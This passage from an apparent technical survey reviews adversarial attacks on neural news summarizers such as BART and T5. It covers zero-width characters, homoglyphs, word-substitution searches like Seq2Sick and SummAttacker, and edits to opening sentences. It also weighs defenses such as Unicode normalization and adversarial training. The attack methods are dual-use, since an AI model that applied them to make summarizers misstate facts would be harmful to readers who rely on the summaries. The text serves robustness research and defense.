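T5's clean-up doesn't always restore the text a reader sees. If "conference" contains a zero-width space, the clean-up turns it into "con ference", which looks like an ordinary typing error. In the backspace trick, the clean-up removes the backspace character but keeps the letter it was supposed to erase, leaving "cXonference".

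### The attack on BART

In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) mainly studied search engines but also attacked three summarizers. They took 500 random CNN/DailyMail articles and used BART-large-CNN to guide the attack. The attack was untargeted, and it was black-box because it needed only BART's summaries.

Most attacks start from a clean document and add changes. This search, which the researchers named Mikado, starts from a fully altered article and takes changes away. For homoglyphs, the starting version replaces every character that has a look-alike. For the other methods, it inserts hidden material between all neighboring characters. The search then repeats four steps:

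1. It makes 20 copies of the current article and removes 250 randomly chosen alterations from each.
2. BART summarizes all 20 copies.
3. The search picks the copy whose summary has the lowest BLEU score against BART's summary of the clean article.
4. If that score is at most 0.1, the copy becomes the current article and the search continues. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous version.

The researchers' "budget" of 0.1 limits how similar the two summaries may be, not how much of the article the attacker may change. They also cleaned the summaries before scoring them, because BART can copy hidden characters into its output, and BLEU would then count two identical-looking words as different.

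They then gave the finished articles to two DistilBART models that the search had never used. These are smaller versions of BART with half as many decoder layers. The table shows one minus BLEU, so 100% would mean that the new summary had nothing in common with the earlier one by this measure.

| Hidden change | BART-large-CNN | DistilBART, CNN version | DistilBART, XSum version |
|---|---|---|---|
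| Zero-width space | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 97% | 87% | 89% |
| Zero-width joiner | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Homoglyphs | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Deletion controls | 94% | 88% | 87% |

The researchers left out direction controls because they couldn't reliably clean them from the summaries.

The BART figures are high partly because the search accepts a version only if BLEU is at most 0.1, which makes one minus BLEU at least 90% for every article it manages to simplify. The DistilBART figures are better evidence, since nobody selected the articles for their effect on those models. Even so, they show transfer only between closely related models. Both DistilBART models are derived from BART and split text in the same way, so anything that breaks up BART's tokens also breaks up theirs.

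The experiment did not include T5, and the results are hard to extend to it because it uses a different tokenizer. If a zero-width space followed every letter of "conference", T5 would probably receive "c o n f e r e n c e". This could also do a lot of damage, but through a different mechanism.

Boucher and colleagues suggest that the attack works because a normal vocabulary lacks the hidden characters, which makes the altered sentences meaningless to the model. This explanation doesn't fully fit BART, which can represent every character. BART more likely struggles because it receives familiar words as long, unfamiliar sequences of small pieces.

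Those sequences may also push most of the article past BART's input limit of 1,024 tokens. A 700-word article has roughly 4,000 characters. With a zero-width space between every two characters, the letters can't join into longer pieces, so the tokenizer produces about 8,000 tokens, and only the first 90 words or so would fit. More of the article fits as the search removes alterations, but Boucher and colleagues don't report how many remained at the end, or what BART writes from a clean article cut off at the same point. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from the cutoff instead of from BART misreading the altered text.

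Their tests on chatbots avoid the length problem because the inputs were short article titles. With Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, zero-width characters lowered the chrF similarity between the new and old answers by 30% to 36%, while homoglyphs lowered it by 85%. BART's results show no such gap, but the stopping rule could have hidden one because it pushes every method toward the same score.

### What the new summaries got wrong

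Boucher and colleagues published three pairs of summaries but did not name the model that produced them. One article reported that the director Michelle MacLaren was leaving the film *Wonder Woman*. The original summary gives that news and adds that the film is still due for release in June 2017. The new summary begins with a sentence fragment about golden lassos and invisible jets, then mentions when the studio announced MacLaren as director. It ends by reporting that the studio and MacLaren "have decided not to move forward with the movie".

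This pair has a BLEU score of 0.01, and the researchers describe summaries with scores near zero as utterly different from the correct ones. Yet the last sentence still contains the main news. The bigger problem is that a reader could easily conclude that the studio had canceled the film. BLEU can't detect this because it counts only shared wording.

Another article was about Daniel Boykin, an employee of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens airline passengers. The original summary reports that he entered a woman's home several times and that police found more than 90 videos and 1,500 photos of her. The new summary reports that he filmed a female co-worker in a staff restroom and that his job was administrative. It may be entirely accurate, but it omits the break-ins and the scale of the offense. It also contains the odd spelling "TSA-on-ly", possibly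 because a hidden character split the word.

The remaining article reviewed a television season. The original summary covers three series, including *The Americans*. The new summary drops the other two, gives the title of a finale, and adds that the History Channel's first scripted series "wraps up on Thursday". Since *The Americans* is the only series named, a reader might think it is the History Channel series, but it was on a different channel.

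All three new summaries stay on the subject of their articles, but they are worse mostly because minor details replace important ones. Sentences also lose the context that made them clear. Three published examples can't show how often this happened in the 500 articles. Nobody checked the summaries against the articles, and the experiment used neither the reference summaries nor a measure of factual consistency.

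A baseline comparing BART's summaries of the unaltered articles with the human-written references would also have helped, by showing how low BLEU can be between two good summaries of the same article.

### Invisible is not the same as small

To a person reading a screen, text looks the same with one zero-width space or a thousand, so Boucher argues that an attacker loses nothing by making more hidden changes. But software can count the characters and easily flag an article that has twice as many as it displays. Some of the homoglyphs on Unicode's lists also differ visibly from the letters they replace.

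The experiment therefore doesn't show that a few hidden characters can mislead BART. In translation, Boucher tested one to five changes per sentence and found every model vulnerable, often to changes picked at random. A summarizer has many more sentences to draw on in a news article, so one damaged sentence may matter less. Thota and Nilizadeh put homoglyphs only in a document's opening sentences.

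Larger models don't fully solve the problem. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models can often read a homoglyph as the usual character, but that Gemini failed to recognize one version of the digit 7 that people could read easily. *TokSuite* (2025) compares models with different tokenizers on questions that contain homoglyphs and zero-width characters. A similar test on summaries could show how much of BART's weakness comes from its tokenizer.

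### Cleaning the text

The simplest defense is to clean a document before the summarizer receives it. For English text, a short program can delete zero-width characters without losing meaning. For deletion and direction controls, the program should carry out each backspace, removing the letter before it, and put characters in the order a screen would show. If it only strips these controls, the extra letters stay in the text and the account number stays 1234.

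Homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, are harder to handle. Many programs apply Unicode normalization, which converts different codes for the same character into one form. *Data interference* (2025), a study of hidden character differences in text collections, describes the two kinds of equivalence behind this process. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of one character, such as "é" as a single code or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants in style or width, such as the full-width "Ａ" and the ordinary "A". The NFC form handles only canonical equivalence, while NFKC handles both.

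Neither normalization form converts a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because they are separate letters that look alike. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that NFKC, applied with Python's standard normalization library, removed 96% of compatibility substitutions but left 93% of substitutions from other alphabets in place. T5's built-in clean-up is a variant of NFKC, so it probably misses most substitutions from other alphabets too.

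Nemecek and colleagues were studying watermarks, hidden signals that a program adds to finished text by swapping in look-alikes and inserting invisible characters. Anything that survives cleaning as a watermark could also survive as an attack. They measured capacity, the average number of hidden bits that each character can carry:

$$\kappa_{\text{sub}} = \sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 |S(c)|$$

Here $p(c)$ is how often the character $c$ occurs in the language, and $S(c)$ is the set containing $c$ and its look-alikes. A letter with eight possible forms carries three bits. If cleaning merges those forms into four, the letter still carries two bits, so a cleaning step can remove half of the forms and leave two thirds of the capacity. Invisible characters add separate capacity at each gap between characters.

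The table gives averages for 40 language varieties in 24 scripts.

| Cleaning step | Capacity that remains | What mainly gets through |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | 99% | Almost everything |
| Stripping characters from words that mix scripts | 93% | Variants within one script, invisible characters |
| NFKC | 83% | Look-alikes from other scripts, invisible characters |
| Mapping look-alikes to a shared form | 68% | Invisible characters |
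| Copying and pasting, if it drops zero-width characters | 51% | Look-alikes |

No single step was enough, but when Nemecek and colleagues together mapped look-alikes, removed invisible characters, applied NFKC-style folding and merged different space characters, their detector did no better than chance in any language.

Despite that result, the combined method doesn't always restore the original text, because Unicode's mapping of look-alikes also changes ordinary letters. It turns "m" into "rn", so "minister" becomes "rninister". The mapping is meant for comparing strings, such as two web addresses. A summarizer needs a table that maps unusual characters to normal ones and leaves normal ones unchanged.

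*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses such a table in a detector of AI-written text. The table covers Cyrillic, Greek, wide and decorative letters, and later steps remove accents and invisible formatting characters. Cleaning worked well on the text to be classified. Cleaning the training data as well was a mistake, because it removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn. The same may hold for a summarizer trained on altered documents, but detection is a much simpler task.

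### The cost for other languages

Converting every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one would ruin a Russian document, so Boucher suggests checking one word at a time. An English sentence may contain a Russian word, but a single word rarely mixes the two alphabets. The program can therefore find each word's main alphabet and convert only the letters that don't belong to it. This rule misses words made entirely of look-alikes, such as "сосоа" in Cyrillic letters, and swaps within one alphabet, such as a capital "I" for a small "l".

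The effect of stripping letters from mixed-script words depends on the script. Nemecek and colleagues found that it left 94% to 98% of the capacity from look-alikes in Latin, Arabic and East Asian text, but only about 65% in South and Southeast Asian scripts, because their look-alikes mostly come from related scripts and are easier to detect.

A filter that deletes invisible characters can damage correctly written words in Arabic and many South Asian scripts, where zero-width joiners and non-joiners change how letters connect. Removing accents can change a word's meaning in German, where "schön" means "beautiful" and "schon" means "already".

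Even NFKC can introduce errors. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC erases some distinctions that carry meaning, especially in mathematics. For example, it turns a raised 9 into an ordinary one, so "10⁹" (a billion) becomes "109". If T5's file contains the default rule, T5 receives "109" whenever a document contains "10⁹", even without an attacker.

A program could instead leave the text alone and warn a person about unusual characters, but these characters also appear for innocent reasons. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were putting narrow no-break spaces in long answers. Some people thought the spaces were a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

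Boucher also tested a defense that needs no list of characters. A program draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. On an English-to-French translation model, the defense stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread normal words. A single misread digit or name could harm a summary more than this average loss suggests.

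## Replacing single words

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a text, because few pairs of words mean exactly the same thing. Inserting a hidden character avoids this problem, since the word looks the same to a reader. Researchers testing word replacement vary in how well they check that the old summary would still be correct, which affects how much their results can show.

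### Seq2Sick and the older summarizers

Cheng and colleagues released Seq2Sick in 2018 and described it as the first attack on encoder-decoder models. They used it on LSTM summarizers, trying either to change the word at every position of a summary or to force chosen keywords into it.

Beam search aside, a summarizer gives each word $y$ a raw score $z_t^{(y)}$ at position $t$ and writes the word with the highest score. To change every word, the attack minimizes

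$$L = \sum_{t} \max\left\{-c,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

where $s_t$ is the original word at position $t$ and $c$ is a small margin. If the original word scores 5 and its best rival scores 3, that position adds 2 to the loss. Once the rival leads by $c$, the attack gains nothing by pushing further there. To insert a keyword, the attack works on the position where that keyword is closest to winning. With several keywords, it skips positions that one of them already holds.

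Finding real words that have this effect is harder. Gradients show how to shift a word's vector, but most shifted vectors don't belong to any word. When Cheng and colleagues shifted the vectors freely and took the nearest real words at the end, the keyword attack failed on all 100 Gigaword texts they tried. Seq2Sick therefore moves the vectors back to those of real words after every step. It also penalizes the sum of the shifts' lengths instead of the sum of their squared lengths. With squares, ten shifts of 0.1 would add only a tenth as much to the penalty as one shift of 1, so the attack would spread small changes over the whole sentence.

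The attack changed the word at every position in 86% of Gigaword summaries and in 84% to 85% of summaries on two other news datasets. It also forced two keywords into 96.5% of Gigaword summaries, with about five changes per text.

A summary can change at every position and still be roughly accurate. "Floods on yangtze river continue" and "heavy floods on yangtze river continue" differ at every position because the extra word shifts all the others by one. In one published success, the attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" in a sentence about the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic, which made the sentence nonsense. The summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The new headline is still roughly accurate, because the original sentence also said that Milosevic might avoid a NATO attack.

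Despite these success rates, Cheng and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder models are harder to fool than image classifiers. An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while a summarizer can write an almost unlimited number of sentences, so forcing one exact sentence is much harder. An attacker can also change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but readers can notice a replaced word.

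The argument about exact sentences is sound, but few attackers would need an exact sentence. An attacker who wants a damaging word in a summary can accept thousands of different sentences, and Seq2Sick could insert a single keyword almost every time. The argument about visibility holds for whole words but not for the look-alike and invisible characters that later attacks used. Cheng and colleagues also relied on published results for image classifiers and didn't test any themselves.

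There is some evidence that newer designs are harder to attack. The one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against a transformer that splits words into pieces, as T5 and BART do.

### How SummAttacker chooses a word

Chen and colleagues designed SummAttacker for BART. Testing every combination of replacements would take too long, so the attack narrows the search in three steps.

SummAttacker chooses which word to replace using cross-attention, the weights that connect each step of writing the summary to the words of the document. It finds the token with the highest attention score over all the steps and replaces the word that contains it. It skips the names of people and places because changing them would change the facts. Chen and colleagues mention no such rule for numbers or organizations.

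BART then proposes ten replacements that are likely in that position. If the word consists of several tokens, the attack combines proposals for the pieces and keeps the ten combinations that are most probable under a language model. It removes antonyms and very common words such as "the". The remaining words fit the sentence but need not be synonyms of the original. In "ministers approved the plan", for example, "announced" can replace "approved" as easily as "endorsed" can.

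Finally, the attack chooses among the candidates with the gradient:

$$w' = \arg\max_{w} \cos\left(\mathbf{e}(w) - \mathbf{e}(w_i),\; -\nabla_{\mathbf{e}(w_i)} \log P(y \mid x; \theta)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(w_i)$ is the vector of the original word and $\mathbf{e}(w)$ that of a candidate, so their difference is the shift the replacement would cause. The gradient points in the direction that raises the probability of the correct summary $y$ fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. The cosine is 1 if the shift points exactly in this reversed, harmful direction and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

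An invented example in two dimensions shows the calculation. Suppose the harmful direction is $(-0.5, 1)$.

| Candidate | Shift | Cosine with the harmful direction | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| C | (−0.04, 0.08) | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The attack ranks A above B because A's shift matches the direction exactly. But cosine similarity ignores length, so C ties with A even though its shift is only a tenth as long. The dot product, which Michel and colleagues used in their attack on translation models, accounts for length and ranks C last. Neither rule is clearly better, because a gradient poorly predicts the effect of a long shift.

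Chen and colleagues varied the number of candidate replacement words and found that every summarizer they tested did worse when the attack had more candidates. They attribute this to the larger search, which can find a more harmful word. But a longer list also includes words that fit the sentence less well, which may account for some of the extra damage.

### The damage to summaries

SummAttacker could replace one word in each Gigaword document and 5% of the tokens in each CNN/DailyMail article, or about 35 words in an average article. Chen and colleagues equate the one word with 1% of the tokens, but the "confecence" sentence has only 25 words, so one word is 4% of it.

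The attack lowered every summarizer's scores in the study. On Gigaword, SSTIA, a training method that mixes likely alternative words into the decoder's input, lost 4.01 points of ROUGE-1 and ended at 36.55. On CNN/DailyMail, the average of the three ROUGE scores fell by 7.33 points for R3F, a fine-tuning method that uses random noise. BART's ROUGE-1 under attack was 35.23 on Gigaword and 36.45 on CNN/DailyMail. Lewis and colleagues had reported 44.16 for BART on unchanged CNN/DailyMail articles, so BART may have lost nearly 8 points there, if both versions of it performed equally well before the attack.

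*IndoSum-Attacker* (Hilmi, 2025), a thesis on Indonesian news, gives a rough idea of what the missing control with random synonyms might show. It altered articles by replacing words with synonyms, by inserting, deleting and swapping words at random, and by translating text into another language and back. Back-translation did the most damage, lowering BART's ROUGE-L from 0.532 to 0.491 at a modification level of 50%. Synonym replacement presumably lowered the score by less than those 4 points, even though it changed far more than one word per document. The languages and datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that SummAttacker's choice of word matters.

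It is less clear that the attacked documents kept their meaning. The doctoral students who rated them scored them slightly lower for meaning than the originals. The average grammar score also fell, from 4.7 to 4.5 on Gigaword and from 4.6 to 4.2 on CNN/DailyMail. The students agreed only moderately with one another. Chen and colleagues also compared each attacked document with its original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. Out of a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.96 on Gigaword and 0.94 on CNN/DailyMail.

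Such high similarities are weak evidence that individual replacements preserve meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four attacks on programs that sort texts into categories in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. One of them, BAE, takes its replacements from a language model, as SummAttacker does, and accepts a change only if the same sentence encoder gives a similarity of at least 0.936. Crowdworkers saw each replacement in context and rated how well it preserved the meaning from 1 to 7, and BAE's replacements averaged 1.85. SummAttacker's filter for antonyms probably helps, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask their raters about individual replacements.

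Hauser and colleagues also point out that the risk of changing the meaning grows with the number of replacements. If each replacement preserves the meaning with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ do so with probability $p^k$. Even at 95% per word, the chance that 35 replacements all preserve the meaning is only 17%. Requiring this of every replacement is too strict for summarization, because many words in an article don't affect its summary. But SummAttacker picks words that BART attends to, which are more likely to affect it.

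Chen and colleagues found that ordinary typing errors, taken from a table of real misspellings without searching for harmful ones, lowered SSTIA's scores as well as BART's. In one example, a sentence about a deadly stampede at a Zambian stadium has about a quarter of its words misspelled, including "dieth" for "death" and "fun" for "fans". SSTIA summarized the clean sentence as "overcrowding blamed for stampede in zambia", but its summary of the misspelled one omitted the overcrowding and reported injured fans instead of dead ones. That summary is factually wrong, although a person could still read the misspelled sentence correctly.

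### "Barrister" and "party"

Chen and colleagues published two examples, one about a defendant and one about a president, in which replacing a single word in the input changed BART's summary. One of the new summaries is more misleading than the other.

One input sentence reported that a judge had ordered September 11 conspirator Zacarias Moussaoui out of court after he repeatedly rejected his court-appointed defense attorney. The attack replaced "attorney" with "barrister", which changed the end of BART's summary from "after rejecting defense attorneys" to "after rejecting defense barris".

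A barrister is a lawyer who argues cases in court in England and some other countries. The word is odd in a report on an American trial, but readers would understand it and the old summary would still be correct, so BART made a genuine mistake. It probably copied only the first pieces of a word that its tokenizer had split. The result looks careless, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone because the rest of the summary is accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that British and American writers could get summaries of different quality. This is plausible, but one example is not enough to show it.

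The other sentence described Barack Obama imploring voters to support "his government's economic policies" shortly before midterm elections. The attack changed "government" to "party". BART's summary went from "obama says voters should back his economic policies" to "obama urges voters to back gop economic policies", although Obama is a Democrat and the GOP is the Republican Party.

"Government" and "party" aren't synonyms here. A president's government and party may have different policies, and a request to support the party's policies sounds more like campaigning. The change could therefore justify a different summary, such as one that mentions the Democrats, but "gop" is wrong for both versions of the sentence. The example is flawed as a test of synonyms, but it still exposes a serious error. Readers would find this error much harder to notice than "barris", because the false headline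 is fluent and names a real party.

Some other published failures are milder. After the attack replaced "spokesman" with "spokesperson", SSTIA's summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Both are accurate, since Fidel Ramos was the president, but the new headline shares fewer words with the reference, which lowers its ROUGE score.

### Proposed causes

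Chen and colleagues suggest that BART has trouble with uncommon words. In 50 cases where the attack had worsened the summary, the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. But they didn't compare these cases with attacked documents whose summaries stayed good. If the replacement words in those documents were just as rare, rarity wouldn't explain the worse summaries.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison of two ways to replace words in movie reviews, which a classifier then labels as positive or negative. Both methods pick words at random, but one replaces them with random synonyms and the other with the synonyms that hurt the classifier most. The replacements were about equally rare in both cases, and much rarer than the original words. The classifier was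 right about 93% of the time on unchanged reviews, 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with the most harmful ones. Rarity alone therefore explains little of the damage to that classifier.

Replacements tend to be rarer than the originals because writers usually choose the common word, and most of its synonyms are less common. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that all four automated attacks it examined replaced words with rarer ones, and that people who wrote attacks by hand did so to a smaller degree.

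A more specific explanation is that models rely on associations learned in training. Chen and colleagues found that "gop" occurred together with "party" six times as often as with "government". When "party" appeared in the sentence about Obama, BART may have drawn on that association without identifying which party he belonged to. Cheng and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern with Seq2Sick, although the two teams studied quite different models. To force "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended", and it generally chose words that had occurred alongside the target keywords in training. This explanation also fits BART's unsupported "greece", but neither team tested it by changing the training data.

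Chen and colleagues' remaining explanation concerns the decoder, whose internal states they compared for clean and attacked versions of 20 documents. The average distance between the paired states grew from 1.8 in the first layer to 2.5 in the last. They connect this growth to the way errors accumulate from word to word in a summary.

The measurement doesn't test that account directly, because it follows the states from layer to layer instead of from word to word. The distance could also grow because the vectors in later layers are longer. Comparing the distance with the vectors' length, and with the drift after a harmless change, would help show whether 2.5 is unusual.

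Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, tested whether changes in attention cause such errors. They reran a sentiment classifier on altered texts that had all fooled it, but replaced its attention weights with those from the original texts. This corrected 87% to 91% of the fully fine-tuned classifier's answers, depending on the attack, so changes in attention evidently caused much of the harm in that classifier. The same experiment on BART's encoder and cross-attention could show whether this is also true of summaries.

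### DASum, a defense that trains on attacks

Chen and colleagues used their findings to design DASum, a way of fine-tuning BART on altered documents as well as clean ones. Written so that lower is better, its training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{adv}}) - \log P(y \mid x, \hat{y}) + \mathcal{L}_c$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a document $x$ and its reference summary $y$. The second pairs the same summary with $x_{\text{adv}}$, the document as altered by SummAttacker. Chen and colleagues also added natural human errors to the training documents at a rate of 30%.

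The third term prepares the decoder for uncertain input. During normal fine-tuning, the decoder receives the correct previous word. DASum also creates $\hat{y}$, in which each word is a blend of the vectors of words to which the decoder assigns high probability. Suppose it gives "in" a probability of 0.5 and "for" 0.4. If we count only these two words, the blend is 56% "in" and 44% "for" at the setting used for Gigaword, and 90% "in" and 10% "for" at the sharper setting used for CNN/DailyMail. DASum then picks a random decoder layer and mixes 70% of the normal state at that layer with 30% of the state computed from $\hat{y}$.

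The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c$, penalizes differences between the probabilities the model assigns to summaries for the clean and altered inputs.

DASum had the best scores on attacked documents:

| Summarizer under attack | Gigaword, ROUGE-1 | Gigaword, ROUGE-2 | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 15.64 | 36.45 | 12.29 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 16.90 | 37.49 | 13.05 |
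| DASum | 38.15 | 18.53 | 42.17 | 18.06 |
| DASum without the term for attacked documents | 36.71 | 18.17 | not reported | not reported |

It also lost less than the other summarizers when documents contained typing errors. The distance between clean and attacked states in its last decoder layer was 1.9, compared with 2.5 for BART. Chen and colleagues report that it also scored better on clean documents, so part of its advantage under attack may come from being a better summarizer in general.

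These gains are hard to interpret because SummAttacker produced both the training examples and the test. DASum may have learned to handle unfamiliar wording, or it may have learned the particular replacements that SummAttacker tends to make. The last row of the table, which drops the term for attacked documents, doesn't show which, because that version of DASum still trained on SummAttacker's output through the consistency term, which compares the model's predictions for clean and altered documents. In that row, the advantage over BART on Gigaword falls from 2.92 points to 1.48 in ROUGE-1, but only from 2.89 to 2.53 in ROUGE-2.

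Research on classifiers has had mixed results on how well such training carries over to other attacks. Shen and colleagues found that training on attacked texts did not make their sentiment classifier more robust in most cases, partly because the training and the test used different attacks. Hauser and colleagues had more success by training on many loosely similar words instead of the output of one attack. The success rate of TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, fell from 90% to 30% on restaurant and business reviews, but only from 85% to 52% on news articles.

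A stronger test of DASum would use an attack that was not used in its training. It would also alter the documents specifically to fool DASum, since an attacker could adapt to the defense. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they ran SummAttacker against DASum in this way or tested every model on the documents they had altered to fool BART.

Training a model to ignore replaced words also has a risk. In another published example, SummAttacker changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in a report on hundreds of evacuated homes near the Sun Valley ski resort. SSTIA copied "bonfire" and wrongly placed the resort in California instead of Idaho. DASum wrote "wildfire", although the altered document didn't contain that word. The correction was sensible, because a bonfire would be unlikely to force the evacuation of hundreds of homes. But a model that makes such corrections might also replace an unusual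 word that the writer intended.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured this risk for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. After training on synonym replacements, synonym attacks succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36%. But when the researchers replaced a word with its opposite, so that the right answer changed, the classifier kept its old answer in 63% of cases, up from 56%. Training it to keep synonyms close together and antonyms far apart lowered that figure to about 35%, although synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time. DASum's training includes no examples of changes that should alter the summary, and its consistency term could make the model less likely to respond to them.

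Another way to train a summarizer is to change the encoder's output instead of choosing words to replace in the document. *AdvSumm* (2025) looks for the small shifts in the output vectors that cause the most damage and trains the model to withstand them. This takes less computation than repeatedly generating summaries to find harmful words. The method mainly aims to prevent changes such as a different personal name from producing a biased summary. But a small shift in a vector may not correspond to any change in wording, so this method can't ensure that the correct summary stays the same either.

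### Tests on T5 and newer models

Chen and colleagues didn't test T5, and their results may not carry over to it because its tokenizer and pre-training are different. At least two later studies attacked T5 by replacing words.

Shen and colleagues used T5-base, the 220-million-parameter version, to write headlines for Gigaword texts. They adapted TextFooler and TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word replacements, to make each headline as different as possible from the one T5 wrote for the clean text. BLEU between the two headlines, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.62 after TextBugger and 0.53 after TextFooler. The attacks had more effect on T5's translations into French and German, where the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.48. This fits Chen and colleagues' remark that a summarizer can ignore changes to unimportant parts of a document, whereas a translation has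 to cover everything.

These scores measure only whether T5's wording changed. Shen and colleagues don't report how many headlines became false, and nobody rated whether the altered sentences kept their meaning. They observed that the attacks tended to change adverbs and verb tenses instead of the most important words, which altered the structure of the output. A headline in a different tense can have a much lower BLEU score and still name the right people and events.

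Their defense, which randomly weakens some of the encoder's attention, raised T5's score from 0.53 to 0.58 against TextFooler and from 0.62 to 0.63 against TextBugger. On clean texts, though, the defended model's headlines had a BLEU of only 0.81 against the original ones, so the defense changed ordinary headlines far more than it protected attacked ones. Without a comparison with human-written headlines, it is unclear whether those changes made the headlines worse.

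Thota and Nilizadeh also replaced words with synonyms in the opening sentences of news articles, and the share of T5-small summaries that included those sentences fell from 82.6% to 43.55%.

Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, argue that replacing words rarely affects modern summarizers because these models use information from whole sentences. However, they attacked only PEGASUS, another Google summarizer, and give no results for word replacement. The findings on BART and T5 contradict their claim for wording and ROUGE scores. Most replacements could still leave a summary's main facts intact, but none of these studies counted how many summaries became false.

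Much newer language models are also sensitive to synonyms, at least when they answer questions. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model rewrite test questions with synonyms and gave them to 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Changing the sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64 points. Larger models lost more accuracy on this test.

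Some of that loss may again come from the replacements themselves. In a published example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, replacements changed the correct answer from "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities". The original is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew it might well hesitate over the new version. On SQuAD, where models find the answer in a passage and the researchers did not change the answer's wording, synonyms lowered the average score by only 3.4 points. Larger models tended to lose less on this task, which is closer to summarization because the model is given the source text.

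## Opening sentences, sentence order and paraphrase

SummAttacker uses BART's attention weights to choose which words to replace in the input. An attacker without access to the model's internals can't see those weights. With news articles, such an attacker can still be quite effective by editing only the first few sentences, because summarizers take much of their material from there.

### Lead bias

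Journalists usually put the most important facts at the top of an article and the details further down, a structure called the inverted pyramid. As *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) points out, this makes the first few sentences, or lead, a rather good summary. Models trained on news therefore tend to develop lead bias.

*Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) cites an experiment in which extractive summarizers took up to 58% of their sentences from the lead. Training them on articles with shuffled sentences made them considerably worse, but only for news. Position had evidently helped them find the important sentences in news articles, and the sentences' content didn't fully make up for its loss.

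Relying on the opening is reasonable if people do the same. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, therefore count a model as biased only if it draws on different parts of an article than human summary writers do. They match each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, divide the article into ten equal segments, and compare where the model and the people found their material. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which for ten segments in a row is

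$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left|M_k - H_k\right|$$

$M_k$ is the share of the model's summary sentences that come from the first $k$ segments, and $H_k$ is the same share for the human summaries. $W$ is 0 if all the model and human summary sentences come from the first segment, and 9 if all the model's come from the first segment and all the human ones come from the last.

By this definition, favoring the opening is mostly correct on CNN/DailyMail, where the human summaries also favor it, but is a fault on XSum, where they draw about evenly on the whole article. Chhabra and colleagues found BART heavily biased on all four datasets they used, but they tested it without the fine-tuning it needs to summarize well. GPT-3.5 had little bias on three of the datasets but favored the opening on XSum.

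### Editing the first document

Thota and Nilizadeh used lead bias to choose where to edit. Robustsumm's *Framework of Adversarial Perturbations*, a web page for their software, describes the preparation. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on public data and compares its summaries with different sections of the documents. If the summaries most resemble the openings, the attacker edits the first two or three sentences of the first document. The aim is to keep those sentences out of the summary. (Thota and Nilizadeh also altered training data, which a later section covers.)

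They fine-tuned BART-large, T5-small and PEGASUS-large on news from Multi-News and scientific abstracts from Multi-XScience, using 2,000 random samples from each dataset. Each input combined two or three documents and came close to BART's limit of 1,024 tokens.

Thota and Nilizadeh tried eleven kinds of change: four to characters, three to words, three to whole sentences and one to the order of the documents. For the character and word changes, they picked targets with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. The table shows how often summaries of Multi-News articles included the opening sentences.

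| Change | BART-large | T5-small | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 82.6% | 92.7% | 91.45% | 94.93% |
| Letter inserted | 18.8% | 23.9% | 91.36% | 90.37% | 93.14% |
| Letter deleted | 17.43% | 20.51% | 92.13% | 91.45% | 92.9% |
| Letters swapped | 26.7% | 25.89% | 91.5% | 91.23% | 92.8% |
| Letter replaced with a homoglyph | 14.4% | 18.77% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 82.89% |
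| Word deleted | 23.2% | 26.51% | 78.49% | 80.11% | 76.03% |
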